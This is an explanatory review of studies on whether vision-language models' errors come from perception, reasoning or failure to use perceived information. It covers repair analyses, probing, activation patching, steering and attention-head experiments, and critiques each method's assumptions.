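The bars mean the number of errors in each set. Hiding the question makes it harder, though not impossible, for the describer to do some of the reasoning too, which was a worry about Wang and colleagues' descriptions of puzzle pictures. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the question is where two curves cross on an economics chart. Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, put the crossing at a GDP of 500 and answered wrongly. It answered correctly when given GPT-5.6 Luna's description, which said that each curve passes through about (400, 600). Reading points off a chart can fairly be called perception, but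 of all the points on the two curves, the description gave the one that answered the question.

The reasoning repair also depends on the description, which here must record what the weaker model perceived. Yang and colleagues checked this by having four models answer questions from 17 benchmarks, both from the pictures and from their own descriptions. Plotted against each other, the two sets of scores lay almost on a straight line (R² = 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit). On average, each model scored 0.1 to 3.4 points lower when it used its descriptions.

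That is good evidence for whole benchmarks, but two equal scores can come from correct answers to different questions. *See, Think, Use* (Ding, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger loss on MathVerse, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. With a chain of thought, the larger Qwen3-VL-8B solved 72.5% from the diagrams but only 60.3% from its own descriptions of them. When a description leaves out something the model did register, the stronger model fails too, and PARA misses a reasoning limit.

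### Errors with more than one remedy

Suppose a model makes 100 errors. Better perception repairs 45 of them and better reasoning repairs 40, but 30 errors are in both groups:

| | Better reasoning repairs it | Better reasoning doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better perception repairs it | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Better perception doesn't | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Only 15 errors specifically need better perception, and 10 specifically need better reasoning. Either remedy repairs the other 30, so those errors have no single cause. For example, a model may be unsure whether a bar in a chart stands for 38% or 40%. It could settle the value by seeing the bar more clearly or by noticing that the other bars add up to 60%.

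Neither remedy alone fixes the last 45. Some may need both, and others may have another cause, such as an answer in the wrong format or a mistake in the answer key. A researcher could begin to separate them by checking which ones the stronger model answers correctly from the picture.

The same data can give three different shares of "perception errors", depending on the definition. The count could be the 15 errors that only better perception repairs, all 45 that it can repair, or the 60 that remain after better reasoning. The second count and the matching count for reasoning don't have to add up to 100%, because together they count twice the 30 errors that either remedy can repair and leave out the 45 that neither repairs.

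The overlap can be very large in practice. On MME, a broad test of visual abilities, better perception repaired 55% of Qwen3-VL-2B's errors and better reasoning repaired 70%. Yang and colleagues also report that better reasoning repaired 94% of the errors that at least one remedy repaired. About 74% of all errors were therefore repairable (0.70 / 0.94), and either remedy could repair about 51% (0.55 + 0.70 − 0.74). Only about 4% needed better perception specifically, while about 19% needed better reasoning.

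Other studies give every error exactly one label, so their percentages have to add up to 100%. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Seeing to Thinking*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 read the reasoning behind Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers to visual maths problems, and attributed 86.9% of them to perception. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, used GPT-5 to sort Vision-R1's errors, and got 55% perception errors and 33% logical ones, with the rest due to missing knowledge.

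Tian and colleagues also found that many errors labelled as perception errors disappeared when they interrupted the model's reasoning and made it answer early. The picture and the model's ability to perceive it hadn't changed, so in those cases the model could answer correctly before longer reasoning led to the error. The researchers believe that the model attends less to the picture as its text grows, and showing it the picture again at intervals did improve accuracy. But they counted an error as repairable if the model was right at any of several stopping points, so some of those early answers may have been lucky guesses.

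### One benchmark, four models

The balance between perception and reasoning also depends on the model. These are the shares of errors that each remedy repaired on MME:

| Model | Better perception | Better reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 55% | 70% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 38% | 47% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 55% | 53% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79% | 51% |

A developer who wanted to improve Gemma's score on MME would start with perception, while Qwen's developers have more cause to work on reasoning. So it makes little sense to call MME a perception test or a reasoning test without naming the model.

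Small differences in these figures mean little, because Yang and colleagues used only 200 questions per benchmark. Qwen3-VL-4B answers about 92% of ScienceQA questions correctly, which would leave roughly 17 errors in a sample of that size. Repairing one more error would raise the model's headroom by 6 points.

The method is also slightly biased towards perception. A perceptual repair has four chances to succeed, because the model answers with and without the picture for each of two describers. A reasoning repair has two chances, one for each stronger model. On multiple-choice questions, extra attempts correct some errors by luck. A control with irrelevant descriptions would show how many errors disappear just because the model answers again with different text.

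On MathVista, a maths benchmark, all four models had more perceptual than reasoning headroom, which surprised Yang and colleagues. But for Qwen3-VL-4B the figures were only 15% and 6%, and about 82% of its errors remained after both repairs. Perception is the larger of two small known causes of that model's errors, but these results do not show that perception explains most of them.

### What reinforcement learning improves

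Yang and colleagues used PARA to study reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. They found that training helped less on benchmarks where better perception repaired more of the original errors, and more on benchmarks where reasoning repairs made up a larger share of the repairable errors. They conclude that current methods improve reasoning more readily than perception.

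That is plausible, because a reward for the final answer doesn't tell the model whether it misread the picture or reasoned badly. The evidence is thinner than the conclusion, however. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-2B with GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning:

| Benchmark | Perceptual headroom | Score before | Score after | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-Vision | 0.22 | 13.5 | 18.1 | 34% |
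| MMMU | 0.41 | 46.6 | 49.1 | 5% |
| PerceptionBench | 0.43 | 22.7 | 21.3 | −6% |
| MMMU-Pro | 0.46 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 11% |
| VisNumBench | 0.54 | 35.1 | 35.3 | 1% |
| MME | 0.55 | 73.0 | 79.2 | 8% |
| ScienceQA | 0.73 | 86.1 | 88.2 | 2% |

The trend comes almost entirely from MATH-Vision. Without that benchmark, the gains hardly depend on perceptual headroom, and the same is true of the larger Qwen3-VL-4B. MATH-Vision also had the lowest starting score, which makes a large relative gain easier, since a model that already scores 86% can't improve by a third. The finding about reasoning isn't independent evidence, because the share covered by reasoning falls automatically when better perception repairs more errors that better reasoning doesn't. Yang and colleagues describe the results as trends across benchmarks, not predictions for particular tasks.

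They also built GRAD, a training method meant to improve perception. The model attempts each problem eight times, and training makes the worse attempts attend to the same parts of the picture as the best one. Perceptual headroom fell on five of the seven benchmarks with GRAD, compared with two with GRPO. But the 2B model improved much more on a maths test, MATH-Vision (from 13.5 to 21.1), than on PerceptionBench (from 22.7 to 24.4), possibly because knowing where to look is part of solving a geometry problem.

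### See, Think, Use

PARA measures how much a stronger model could help, but it has no separate category for a model that perceives something and then does not use it. Ding and colleagues added that category, and their method also works without access to a model's internals because it only requires asking the model extra questions.

In probe A, the model has to draw a box around every instance of the object in question. If the question is how many legs a pig has, it must box each leg. In probe B, the model answers the same question from an accurate text that replaces the picture. Together with the ordinary answer, the probes give five possible outcomes:

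| Boxes | Answer from text | Answer from picture | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Either | Right | Genuine |
| Wrong | Either | Right | Right without seeing |
| Wrong | Either | Wrong | See error |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Think error |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Seen, not used |

These categories don't overlap, but only because the scheme gives perception errors priority. If a model draws the wrong boxes and also fails when given the text, it has two faults, but the table records only a see error. Ding and colleagues didn't run probe B on some benchmarks and assumed the model would have passed it, so "seen, not used" may include some reasoning failures on those benchmarks.

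They then gave two open models more resources. One was a larger budget of visual tokens, the pieces in which the language part receives a picture, so that the model could process it in finer detail. The other was a chain of thought, with a vote among five attempts. They used MathVerse and V*, a test about small objects in large photographs. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Test and model | Neither | More visual tokens | Chain of thought | Both |
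|---|---|---|---|---|
| V*, Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.2 | 82.7 | 58.1 | 82.7 |
| V*, InternVL3.5-8B | 52.9 | 69.6 | 48.7 | 51.8 |
| MathVerse, Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.1 | 56.2 | 72.5 | 75.0 |
| MathVerse, InternVL3.5-8B | 58.0 | 61.7 | 66.5 | 60.6 |

Qwen's results are close to a textbook double dissociation. More visual tokens raised its V* score by 23.5 points and its MathVerse score by about 2, while a chain of thought raised its MathVerse score by 18.4 points and did not improve its V* score. Double dissociations usually compare two patients, but here both changes were made to the same model. The results show that different things limited Qwen's scores on the two tests, though not that Qwen has separate parts for seeing and thinking.

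The V* result remains open to doubt because extra visual tokens carry more detail but also give the network more positions at which to compute. Researchers could separate the two effects by enlarging an already blurred picture, which would add tokens without adding detail. If V* scores then stayed low, the missing detail must have been the problem.

Results on MathVerse also give a reason to distrust error labels based on reading a model's reasoning. If 86.9% of Qwen's remaining errors on MathVerse had been perception errors that a correct description could repair, accurate text should have raised its chain-of-thought score from 72.5% to about 96%, but its actual score from text was 75.9%. Wu and colleagues used other problems and prompts, so the comparison is rough, but a gap of about 20 points is too large to ignore. A model that misreports a diagram in its reasoning can also fail to solve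 the problem when given an accurate description.

### When a model cannot draw boxes

With InternVL, more visual tokens helped on V* and a chain of thought helped on MathVerse, but in both cases using the two together was worse than using the better one alone. Longer reasoning may draw attention away from a detailed picture, as Tian and colleagues suggest. The output limit could also be a cause, since Ding and colleagues stopped InternVL's reasoning on maths after 2,048 tokens, compared with 4,096 for Qwen, and attempts that reached the limit without an answer were left out of the vote.

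Its box-drawing score is a less convincing measure of perception. On V*, InternVL drew correct boxes for only one of the 191 questions (0.5%). Yet the model answered 52.9% of the questions correctly, and 69.6% with more visual tokens, compared with 35.1% without any picture. It must have been getting information from the pictures, so "right without seeing" wrongly describes most of those answers.

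DF could pick up a block whose width she couldn't report, and InternVL could answer questions about objects whose position it couldn't give. In both cases, one test missed information that another revealed. The probe also tests whether a model can draw a box that closely overlaps the object. Ding and colleagues' method therefore works much better for a model like Qwen that has learned to draw boxes, although even Qwen's boxes were right for only 25.1% of V* questions before it received more visual tokens.

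### The shorter wall

Ding and colleagues summarize their model in a formula:

Q ≈ min(SEE, THINK) × USE

Q is the share of correct answers, SEE is the success rate on probe A, and THINK is the success rate on probe B. USE is how often the model's answer changes when its own perception changes. The researchers ask the same question about two versions of a picture, such as a pig with four legs and the same pig with five. Among the pairs for which the model draws different boxes, USE is the share for which it also gives different answers. The measure needs no answer key, but it counts any change, including a change from one wrong answer to another.

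In one analogy, seeing and thinking are two walls of a water tank, which can hold water only up to the height of the shorter one. The formula therefore multiplies the lower of SEE and THINK by USE. If SEE is 0.6 and THINK and USE are both 0.9, the result is 0.54. Raising SEE to 0.8 increases the result to 0.72, but raising THINK to 1 instead leaves it at 0.54.

Taking the minimum of the two stages' success rates assumes that their failures overlap as much as possible, which gives the most optimistic estimate of how often a model gets past both. If a model misperceives 40 questions in 100 and would fail to reason through 10, it gets past both stages on 60 only if all 10 reasoning failures are among the 40 misperceived questions. It gets past both on 54 if the failures are independent, and on 50 if they never coincide.

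The formula's numerical predictions are mostly wrong, and usually too low. On V*, it predicts that InternVL will get at most 0.5% of answers right and Qwen at most 25.1%, but they got 52.9% and 59.2%. The formula doesn't account for guesses or for perception that the boxes miss. Ding and colleagues also expected longer reasoning to reduce USE. With a chain of thought, Qwen's USE fell from 92.2% to 85.9% on BEAF, a set of photographs from which editors have removed one object. But InternVL's USE didn't fall on BEAF, and a related measure of use rose for both models on the maths tests.

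The formula does better as a guide to which kind of help to give. Ding and colleagues added visual tokens only when the boxes were wrong and a chain of thought only when the answer from text was wrong. (On MathVerse, they also added visual tokens when the model failed from its own description.) They compared this with the best single setting for all questions:

| Test and model | Best single setting | Tokens per question | Help by diagnosis | Tokens per question |
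|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAF, Qwen | 86.5% | 1,057 | 86.3% | 440 |
| V*, Qwen | 82.7% | 2,509 | 80.6% | 1,941 |
| MathVerse, Qwen | 75.0% | 9,484 | 72.0% | 4,925 |
| MathVerse, InternVL | 66.5% | 2,926 | 65.8% | 1,570 |

The diagnosis mattered, not just the amount of help. On MathVerse, Qwen scored 72.0% when the help followed the diagnosis, 63.7% when the same amount of help went to randomly chosen questions, and 56.0% when the remedies were swapped. On V*, swapping the remedies lowered the score from 80.6% to 58.6%. The test showed little for InternVL on V*, because the boxes were wrong so often that 99% of the questions received more visual tokens anyway.

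This is the best evidence in the study that the two diagnoses correspond to something real, but the token savings are partly theoretical. The researchers used the answer key to decide whether each probe had succeeded and left the probes out of the token counts. A working system would instead have to predict which stage will fail. Signals such as the model's uncertainty about its first word predicted wrong boxes fairly well, but were no better than chance at predicting when Qwen would fail when working from its own description of a diagram.

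### The five-legged pig

Supplying better perception or better reasoning did little for pictures that contradict what everybody knows. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) made such pictures for *Vision Language Models are Biased* by editing familiar things, for example by adding a leg to an animal or a fourth stripe to an Adidas logo. They tested five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. All five correctly answered every question about a sample of unedited pictures. On the edited ones, their counting accuracy averaged 17.05%, and it was 1.01% for birds with three legs and 2.50% for mammals with five. Across the whole test, 75.70% of the answers matched the familiar fact, such as two legs for a bird.

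When Vo and colleagues printed the subject's name on the picture, the models relied more on familiar facts and their accuracy fell by another 2 to 6 points. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21.09 points. They think the background encourages the familiar answer, but removing it may also make the legs easier to see. On some questions, accuracy rose with longer reasoning to about 40%, then fell as the reasoning got longer still.

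These results don't show whether the models failed to register the extra leg or registered it and answered from memory. The boxes Qwen drew in Ding and colleagues' study help separate the two explanations. When an edit changed the number of boxes, Qwen's answer changed only 10.9% of the time. For one edited image of a pig, it boxed five legs and still answered four. When given the correct count in a sentence, it answered every question correctly, so the counting question wasn't too hard for it.

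Ding and colleagues' figures only partly support their claim that the failure on these pictures lies in use. Qwen's wrong answers were failures of use on 26.5% of the questions and see errors on 69.3%. For InternVL, see errors made up 88.6%. So most of the time, the models also drew the wrong number of boxes. The true share of see errors could be even higher, since the probe checks only the number of boxes, and five boxes would pass even if one were on the tail.

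Ding and colleagues corrected some of the errors by putting the model's own boxes into the prompt before the question. With more visual tokens, this raised Qwen's accuracy from 8.1% to 29.8%. InternVL's answers also followed its boxes more often, but its accuracy fell from 10.5% to 7.2% because the boxes were usually wrong. On BEAF, Qwen sometimes drew a box around an object that was no longer there. It answered 46.7% of those questions correctly without the boxes in the prompt, but none correctly with them.

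Drawing boxes may also make a model examine an image more carefully than it does when it only answers a question. "Seen, not used" could then mean that Qwen can find the fifth leg when told to mark each one, but hadn't registered it when it answered four. The boxes can't show whether it had, because the model draws them in response to a separate request.

A more common test of whether a model uses a picture is to replace it with a plain grey one and see whether the answer changes. This changed 94.6% of Qwen's answers on the edited pictures, but that doesn't show that Qwen was using them well. Qwen gave the familiar number for 75.9% of the questions when it had the edited picture, and for only 16.6% without any picture. Seeing that the animal was a pig was apparently enough to make Qwen answer four, so removing the picture also removed the cause of the mistake.

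## Evidence a model holds but does not use

Qwen's boxes around the pig's legs couldn't show what it had detected while answering, but researchers with access to a model's hidden states can examine the same run that produced the wrong answer. A common example is a photograph of a banana recoloured blue. Some vision-language models answer "yellow" when asked for its colour. The encoder may have lost the colour, or the hidden states may encode "blue" without that information determining the answer.

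### Two ways to look for "blue"

Testing for "blue" with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states, takes five steps:

1. Show the model many pictures whose colours the researcher knows, and record the hidden states at one layer.
2. Train the probe to predict the colour from most of these recordings. Training changes only the probe's weights and leaves the model as it was.
3. Test the probe on the remaining recordings.
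4. Compare its results for pictures that the model answered correctly with its results for pictures that the model got wrong.
5. Repeat all this at other layers.

For two colours, the probe computes

p(blue) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Researchers often report the result as an AUC, which is the chance that the probe gives a random blue object a higher score than a random object of the other colour. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

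The layer-by-layer readout, known as the logit lens, needs no training. A model normally converts only its last layer's hidden state into scores for the possible next tokens. The researcher applies the same conversion to earlier layers:

score of "blue" at layer ℓ = norm(hℓ) · u

Here hℓ is the hidden state at layer ℓ of the prompt's last token, where the answer will begin. The function norm rescales it, and u is the model's list of output weights for "blue". If "blue" scores one point higher than "yellow", it is e¹, or about 2.7, times as probable. Suppose "yellow" leads by 6 to 4 at layer 10, "blue" leads by 9 to 8 at layer 20, and "yellow" leads by 12 to 11 at the end. The model answers "yellow", although "blue" was ahead at layer 20.

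A probe can find the colour whenever a weighted sum of the hidden state's values can pick it out. The readout finds it only once the hidden state favours the word "blue", so the readout can easily miss a colour that a probe finds in an early layer.

### The blue banana

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, applied both methods to ten models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. They used 493 pictures of recoloured objects and the same objects in their usual colours. They published probe results for seven of the models, and the AUC was above 0.86 in all seven after only a tenth of the layers. These are five of them, with "blue" standing for whatever colour the picture showed:

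| Model | "Blue" ahead at the last layer | Early probe AUC | Probe's confidence in "blue" when it finished ahead | Probe's confidence when it finished behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 | 58% | 1.000 | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Qwen2-VL | 75% | 0.995 | 0.905 | 0.909 |
| LLaVA-Next | 82% | 0.865 | 0.517 | 0.521 |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 91% | 0.939 | 0.653 | 0.650 |
| BLIP-2 | 92% | 0.976 | 0.812 | 0.797 |

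The probe was perfectly accurate on InternVL2's hidden states, yet InternVL2 favoured the usual colour more often than any other model. Within each model, the probe was about equally accurate whichever colour the model favoured. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also measured how far the hidden states moved when the object changed from its usual colour to the new one. In six of the ten models, this distance didn't differ significantly between successes and failures, and in three it was larger for failures. In the tenth, LLaVA-v1.5, it was about 16% smaller for failures, so weak encoding may explain some of that model's errors.

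Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models perceive the colour but fail at "arbitration", which means resolving a conflict between the picture and the remembered colour. The table supports this, though the researchers acknowledge that probes trained on specific attribute labels would better test whether the hidden states contain the colour itself or something correlated with it. For example, a probe might detect that an object looks recoloured without detecting that it is blue.

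The readout may also miscount the errors. InternVL2 failed on 42% of the pictures by this measure, but it named the right colour 83.6% of the time in a later test. In InternVL2 and LLaVA-Next, "blue" ranked between 69th and 559th among the possible next tokens, so the models were probably about to write something else first, such as "The". The colour ranked higher at that point may not be the one the model goes on to name, so some of the "failures" in the table may have ended in correct answers.

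Across seven models, the share of successes correlated at 0.85 with the final lead of "blue" over the usual colour, and at only 0.20 with the strength of the encoding. But a success here just means that "blue" finished ahead, so models with larger leads will almost automatically have more successes.

### Swapping in a yellow banana

A probe can only show that hidden states vary with the colour. To find out whether those states affect the answer, researchers change them while the model is running. In activation patching, they save the hidden states from a run with a yellow banana, then run the model with the blue one and replace its hidden states at one layer with the saved ones.

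Nooralahzadeh and colleagues did this with nine models and 100 pictures each. Replacing the hidden states at every position changed the answer from the picture's colour to the usual colour in 60% to 84% of cases. This result was almost certain in advance, although they regard it as proof that the chosen layer causes the decision. Later layers work from the hidden states they receive from the layer before, so replacing all of these replays the rest of the yellow-banana run, in which "yellow" is the correct answer. It is also unsurprising that no swap changed "yellow" to "blue", since the new hidden states came from a yellow banana.

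Replacing only the image tokens' states had nearly the same effect as the full swap in most models, though in Qwen2-VL it produced 57 changes compared with 82. Replacing only the last token's state switched the answer to the usual colour in 0% to 1% of cases. At that layer, the colour is evidently still spread over the image tokens and hasn't yet reached the last token, where the answer forms.

These swaps explain where correct answers come from. Steering bears more directly on the wrong ones. The researchers averaged the hidden states for recoloured pictures and for ordinary ones, and added a multiple of the difference at every position:

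h′ = h + α (mean for recoloured pictures − mean for ordinary pictures)

A second version of the steering split the hidden states into many features, then strengthened the 50 most typical of recoloured pictures and weakened the 50 most typical of ordinary ones. On 293 new pictures, the best settings raised the accuracy of three models by 1.4 to 3.8 percentage points. InternVL2, which gained the most, had got about 48 pictures wrong without steering. Steering corrected 14 of these but turned 3 correct answers into wrong ones.

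A gain of 3.8 points is modest if "blue" is already clearly present and only loses out to "yellow" later. Steering also worked best in the early layers and hardly at all where "blue" normally overtakes "yellow". Nooralahzadeh and colleagues think the intervention has to come before the two answers start to compete. But strengthening the picture's signal early on would also help if that signal were too weak, so the gains don't separate poor perception from poor arbitration. The added difference is an average over many colours, so it may represent "unusual colour" rather than blue. A useful control would test whether adding it makes the models misname the colour of ordinary yellow bananas.

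### The heads that supply the usual colour

Each attention step has many attention heads, which work in parallel and carry different information between tokens. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that determine whether a model answers from the picture or from memory. They showed five models (3 to 10 billion parameters) pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked both what colour the pictured strawberry was and what colour strawberries usually are.

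The models usually answered the first question correctly. On the second, accuracy fell to between 18% and 56%, because they tended to name the colour in the picture. This is the reverse of the blue banana error, since here the picture overrides knowledge the question asks for.

Lietzow and colleagues then kept the picture the same and swapped the output of single heads between the two questions. Only 2.5% to 4.8% of the heads had a marked effect, most of them in the second half of the network. Some redirect information, and a few late ones directly promote a colour name in the output. Disabling the heads that promoted the switch between answers replaced 68% to 96% of the correct "usually" answers with the colour in the picture, but changed only 0.8% to 7.5% of the "here" answers. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that the colour in the picture is the default and that answering from memory requires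 additional processing by these heads. The same search on other odd pictures, such as a snowplough clearing sand, found most of the same heads, though disabling them had a smaller effect.

The study didn't test whether the same heads cause the blue banana error, because it kept only pictures for which a model had answered both questions correctly. The two runs differed only in the question, so the heads may also be responding to the word "usually", as Lietzow and colleagues acknowledge. A model without them might just answer the other question. The researchers also looked for heads by varying the picture and keeping the question fixed. Switching off those heads changed between 1.8% and 40.6% of the "here" answers, so in some models reporting what is in the picture also depends on particular heads.

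An experiment that would connect the two studies is to take cases where a model calls the blue banana yellow, switch off the heads that supply the usual colour, and check whether the answer becomes "blue". If it does, the banana's actual colour was available to the model and usable, but the remembered colour was suppressing it.

### Different places to lose the same information

Zhaoning Zhang's *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) reports that Fu and colleagues, in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), found that simple readouts of the vision encoder beat the full vision-language model on tasks that depend heavily on vision. They attributed the full model's weaker performance to how its language component used the information it received. This agrees with the finding that two small models' encoders retained enough information for BlindTest's circle task.

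Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, distinguish encoding failures, in which the encoder doesn't represent the information, from extraction failures, in which the language part can't retrieve it. They showed three models scatter plots of coloured shapes on a small grid. To test what the encoders represented, they trained a separate probe for each kind of shape, such as a red square, and tested it on grid positions missing from its training pictures. The probes located every point correctly from the encoders of all three models.

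The models did much worse. LLaMA-3.2 listed coordinates with 91% accuracy on the simplest plots and 20% on crowded ones. Probes read the positions less well in the language part than in the encoder, and for LLaVA-OneVision their accuracy dropped sharply and never recovered. Giving these two models the true coordinates improved their answers considerably. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore place the loss mainly at the handoff between the encoder and the language part. InternVL3 is an exception. The positions stayed fairly readable in its language part, and it listed coordinates almost perfectly even for crowded plots. Yet it miscounted the points in every plot that had sixteen, as did the other two models, and the handoff can hardly explain InternVL3's error.

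Zhaoning Zhang found that Qwen3-VL-8B lost information at different stages in two versions of a matching task. The model was shown a marked place in one picture and had to choose the matching place from four in a second picture. When the matching places showed identical squiggles, the model answered 41% correctly, while a probe on the hidden state where the answer forms reached 64%. The model had partly compared the squiggles but lost the result between that hidden state and the answer. When the task was to match parts of different objects, such as the same body part on two animals, the probe did no better than the model. A readout of the image tokens scored 16 points higher than the probe, so the information was lost before that hidden state.

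Zhang used the copied shapes to identify a small set of attention heads that compare the two pictures. These heads hold 0.02% of the parameters, and training only them to match parts of different objects raised accuracy on that task by 25 to 28 points. The information was already in the image tokens, so a finer encoder would have been the wrong fix.

### From "a probe can read it" to "the model perceived it"

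All these studies rely on some version of the following argument:

1. A probe can predict the colour from the model's hidden states.
2. So the hidden states contain the colour, and the probe didn't have to work it out for itself.
3. So later steps can use the colour, which means that the model has registered it.
4. So a wrong answer comes from a failure to use the colour and not from a failure to perceive it.

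The second step does not follow from the first if the probe is powerful enough to compute something the model never does. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. The researcher gives every item a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The model has no representation of these labels, so any success comes from the probe's own ability to learn them. A score of 90% on colours is therefore very weak evidence that the model represents colour if the same kind of probe scores 85% on random labels, and much stronger evidence if it scores 52%.

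Control tasks don't detect when a probe reads the wrong thing. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read facts about simple diagrams of coloured shapes joined by arrows. Some early probes were almost perfect because they reported whatever colour was present, without identifying the shape in question. Adding diagrams without that shape solved the problem, because the probe then had to check for the shape first.

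A probe can also be given information that the model lacks. On Zhaoning Zhang's squiggles, a readout reached 100% when the researcher gave it the locations to examine. Matching squiggles were identical pixel by pixel, so the score reflects the pictures and is not evidence about the model.

The label matters most in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*. Genpei Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of a picture that a question was about and measured how much the probabilities of the next token changed. If p is the probability of a token before the blurring and q its probability afterwards, the measure is

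D = Σ p log(p / q)

summed over all tokens. If "yes" falls from 98% to 90% and "no" takes up the rest, D is about 0.05 with natural logarithms. Zhang used 0.05 as the threshold for calling a model insensitive to the blurring. Six models fell below it on between 40% and 97% of the questions, depending on the model and the test.

On 83 questions, probes on the models' own encoders distinguished blurred pictures from clear ones with 72% to 79% accuracy, while blurring changed the models' preferred token only 2% to 11% of the time. Zhang subtracts the second figure from the first and reports a gap of at least 0.66 for every model. However, a probe that guessed at random would score 50%, and a model that ignored the blurring would change 0% of its answers, so a gap of 0.50 would appear even if the encoder held no information about the blur. The probes also detected blur, which the questions didn't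 ask about. A blurred dog is often still recognizable, so a model that keeps answering "dog" has made no mistake. On one test, Qwen3-VL got only 10.5% of questions wrong in the fifth where its answers were least sensitive to blurring. The study shows that many answers don't depend on the fine detail of one region, which is not enough to establish that the encoder contained better answers.

### Readable information without effects

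A probe may find the right information even if no later step in the model uses it. Tartaglini and colleagues say their own probes may pick up features that the model ignores or needs for something else. The third step in the argument therefore needs an experiment that changes the hidden states.

Yoshida and colleagues tested whether Qwen3-VL-8B uses the information that probes can read from its hidden states. The model was right only 53.9% of the time about which way an arrow pointed, where guessing gives 50%, yet probes could read the direction from its hidden states. The probes' accuracy rose sharply at the words in the question that named the arrow's two ends. The researchers replaced the hidden states that the probes could read with an uninformative average, and compared this with replacing the same number of states at random positions. For a shape's outline, the targeted replacement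 lowered the model's accuracy by up to 56 points more than the random one. For the arrow's direction, it made almost no difference.

That last result doesn't show whether the signal matters, because the model's answers about direction were already close to guessing and could hardly get worse. This kind of test, which works for abilities a model has, is nearly useless for those it seems to lack. Yoshida and colleagues recognize that little change was to be expected. To learn more, a researcher has to strengthen the signal and see whether the answers improve.

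Zhaoning Zhang did so with the squiggles by doubling, quadrupling and, in another run, removing the part of the hidden state from which the probe read the answer. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points each time. The layer could influence the output, since adding the signal for a particular letter switched 2.8% to 3.8% of the answers to that letter, compared with at most 0.4% for random changes of the same size. So the probe had found the right answer in a place where the model wasn't using it. The experiment covered one layer and one way of reading it, and the model may use the same information in another form elsewhere. Still, it shows that information a probe can read isn't necessarily registered by the model. The same doubt applies to the classifiers Datta and colleagues used to read letter counts from hidden states.

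### Biased answers and failed probes

Even if the model's later steps can use the information, the fourth step in the argument can still go wrong, because a model may process everything correctly and still be biased toward one answer. A model biased toward the letter A will often choose A when its other calculations point weakly to C. Zhaoning Zhang allowed for this by adjusting the scores of the four letters, using separate questions to find the right adjustment. The adjustment entirely closed the gap between probe and answers for Qwen3-VL-2B on familiar shapes, but gaps of 19 to 21 points remained for the larger Qwen3-VL-8B. Without this check, the small model's letter bias would have looked like the deeper problem in the large model.

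Zhang also split the task with familiar shapes into two parts, naming the marked shape and finding the letter next to a named shape. Qwen3-VL-8B could do both. Multiplying its success rates on the two parts gives about 82%, but it answered the combined question correctly only 63% of the time. It often failed to connect the two abilities, much like the chatbots that miscounted the r's in "strawberry".

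A failed probe doesn't show that the model lacks the information. The information may be in a form the probe can't read, or spread over many positions. Suppose a researcher tests whether a model has registered how many blocks of each colour are in a picture by training a probe on 100 pictures, with the image tokens in each picture averaged together. The averaging may blur the counts, and 100 examples may be too few to learn from. A probe that reads each position separately and trains on many more examples might succeed on the same model's hidden states.

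The sharp drop in the positions a probe can read from LLaVA-OneVision doesn't alone establish that the model lost them, because the language part may have changed their format without discarding them. The model's own poor lists of coordinates make a real loss more likely. Before reporting a perception limit, a researcher should try stronger probes and check each one against random labels to make sure it is reading what the model holds rather than learning the task itself.

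### Perception, reasoning or neither

The best argument for counting failures of use as failures of perception comes from how we describe human sight. When a man looking for his keys passes his eyes straight over them, everyone would say that he didn't see them, even though his retina responded to them. An encoder resembles a retina in this respect, so by the same reasoning, a model hasn't perceived what its encoder contains until the rest of the system uses it. From the outside, a model whose encoder registers a blue banana but which calls it yellow behaves just like one that can't detect blue.

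Suppose a model is shown a picture of a blue banana and says it is yellow. The best argument that this is a reasoning failure is that memory is also evidence. Photographs can have odd lighting or faulty colours, and people rightly believe that a banana is yellow even under a blue lamp. If yellow bananas are 1,000 times as common as blue ones, and the picture is 200 times as likely to come from a blue banana as from a yellow one, the odds still favour yellow by 5 to 1. A model that answers "yellow" for this reason has registered the colour and weighed it against what it knows. Its mistake is to give memory too much weight when the question is about the picture, and weighing evidence badly is a reasoning failure.

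Others would separate failures to use evidence from both perception and reasoning limits. If the colour made no difference to the answer, the model drew no conclusion from "blue", so it didn't draw a bad one. If it can name the colour when asked in another way, it can also detect it. A prompt that mentions the neglected fact may fix the failure, whereas a sharper picture or more training in reasoning wouldn't address it directly. When Ding and colleagues put Qwen's own boxes into the prompt, Qwen answered more questions about edited animals correctly, although the boxes added no new information about the pictures.

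The third view is the most useful, but it shouldn't cover every case in which a probe outperforms a model. If the information affects no answer, however the researcher asks or intervenes, the model hasn't registered it, and the failure is a perception limit. Some extraction failures may be of this kind. If the information clearly changes the probabilities but memory outweighs it, the model has used it but combined it badly with the rest, which is a reasoning limit. In a failure of use, which lies between these, the information can guide other answers but barely affects this one.

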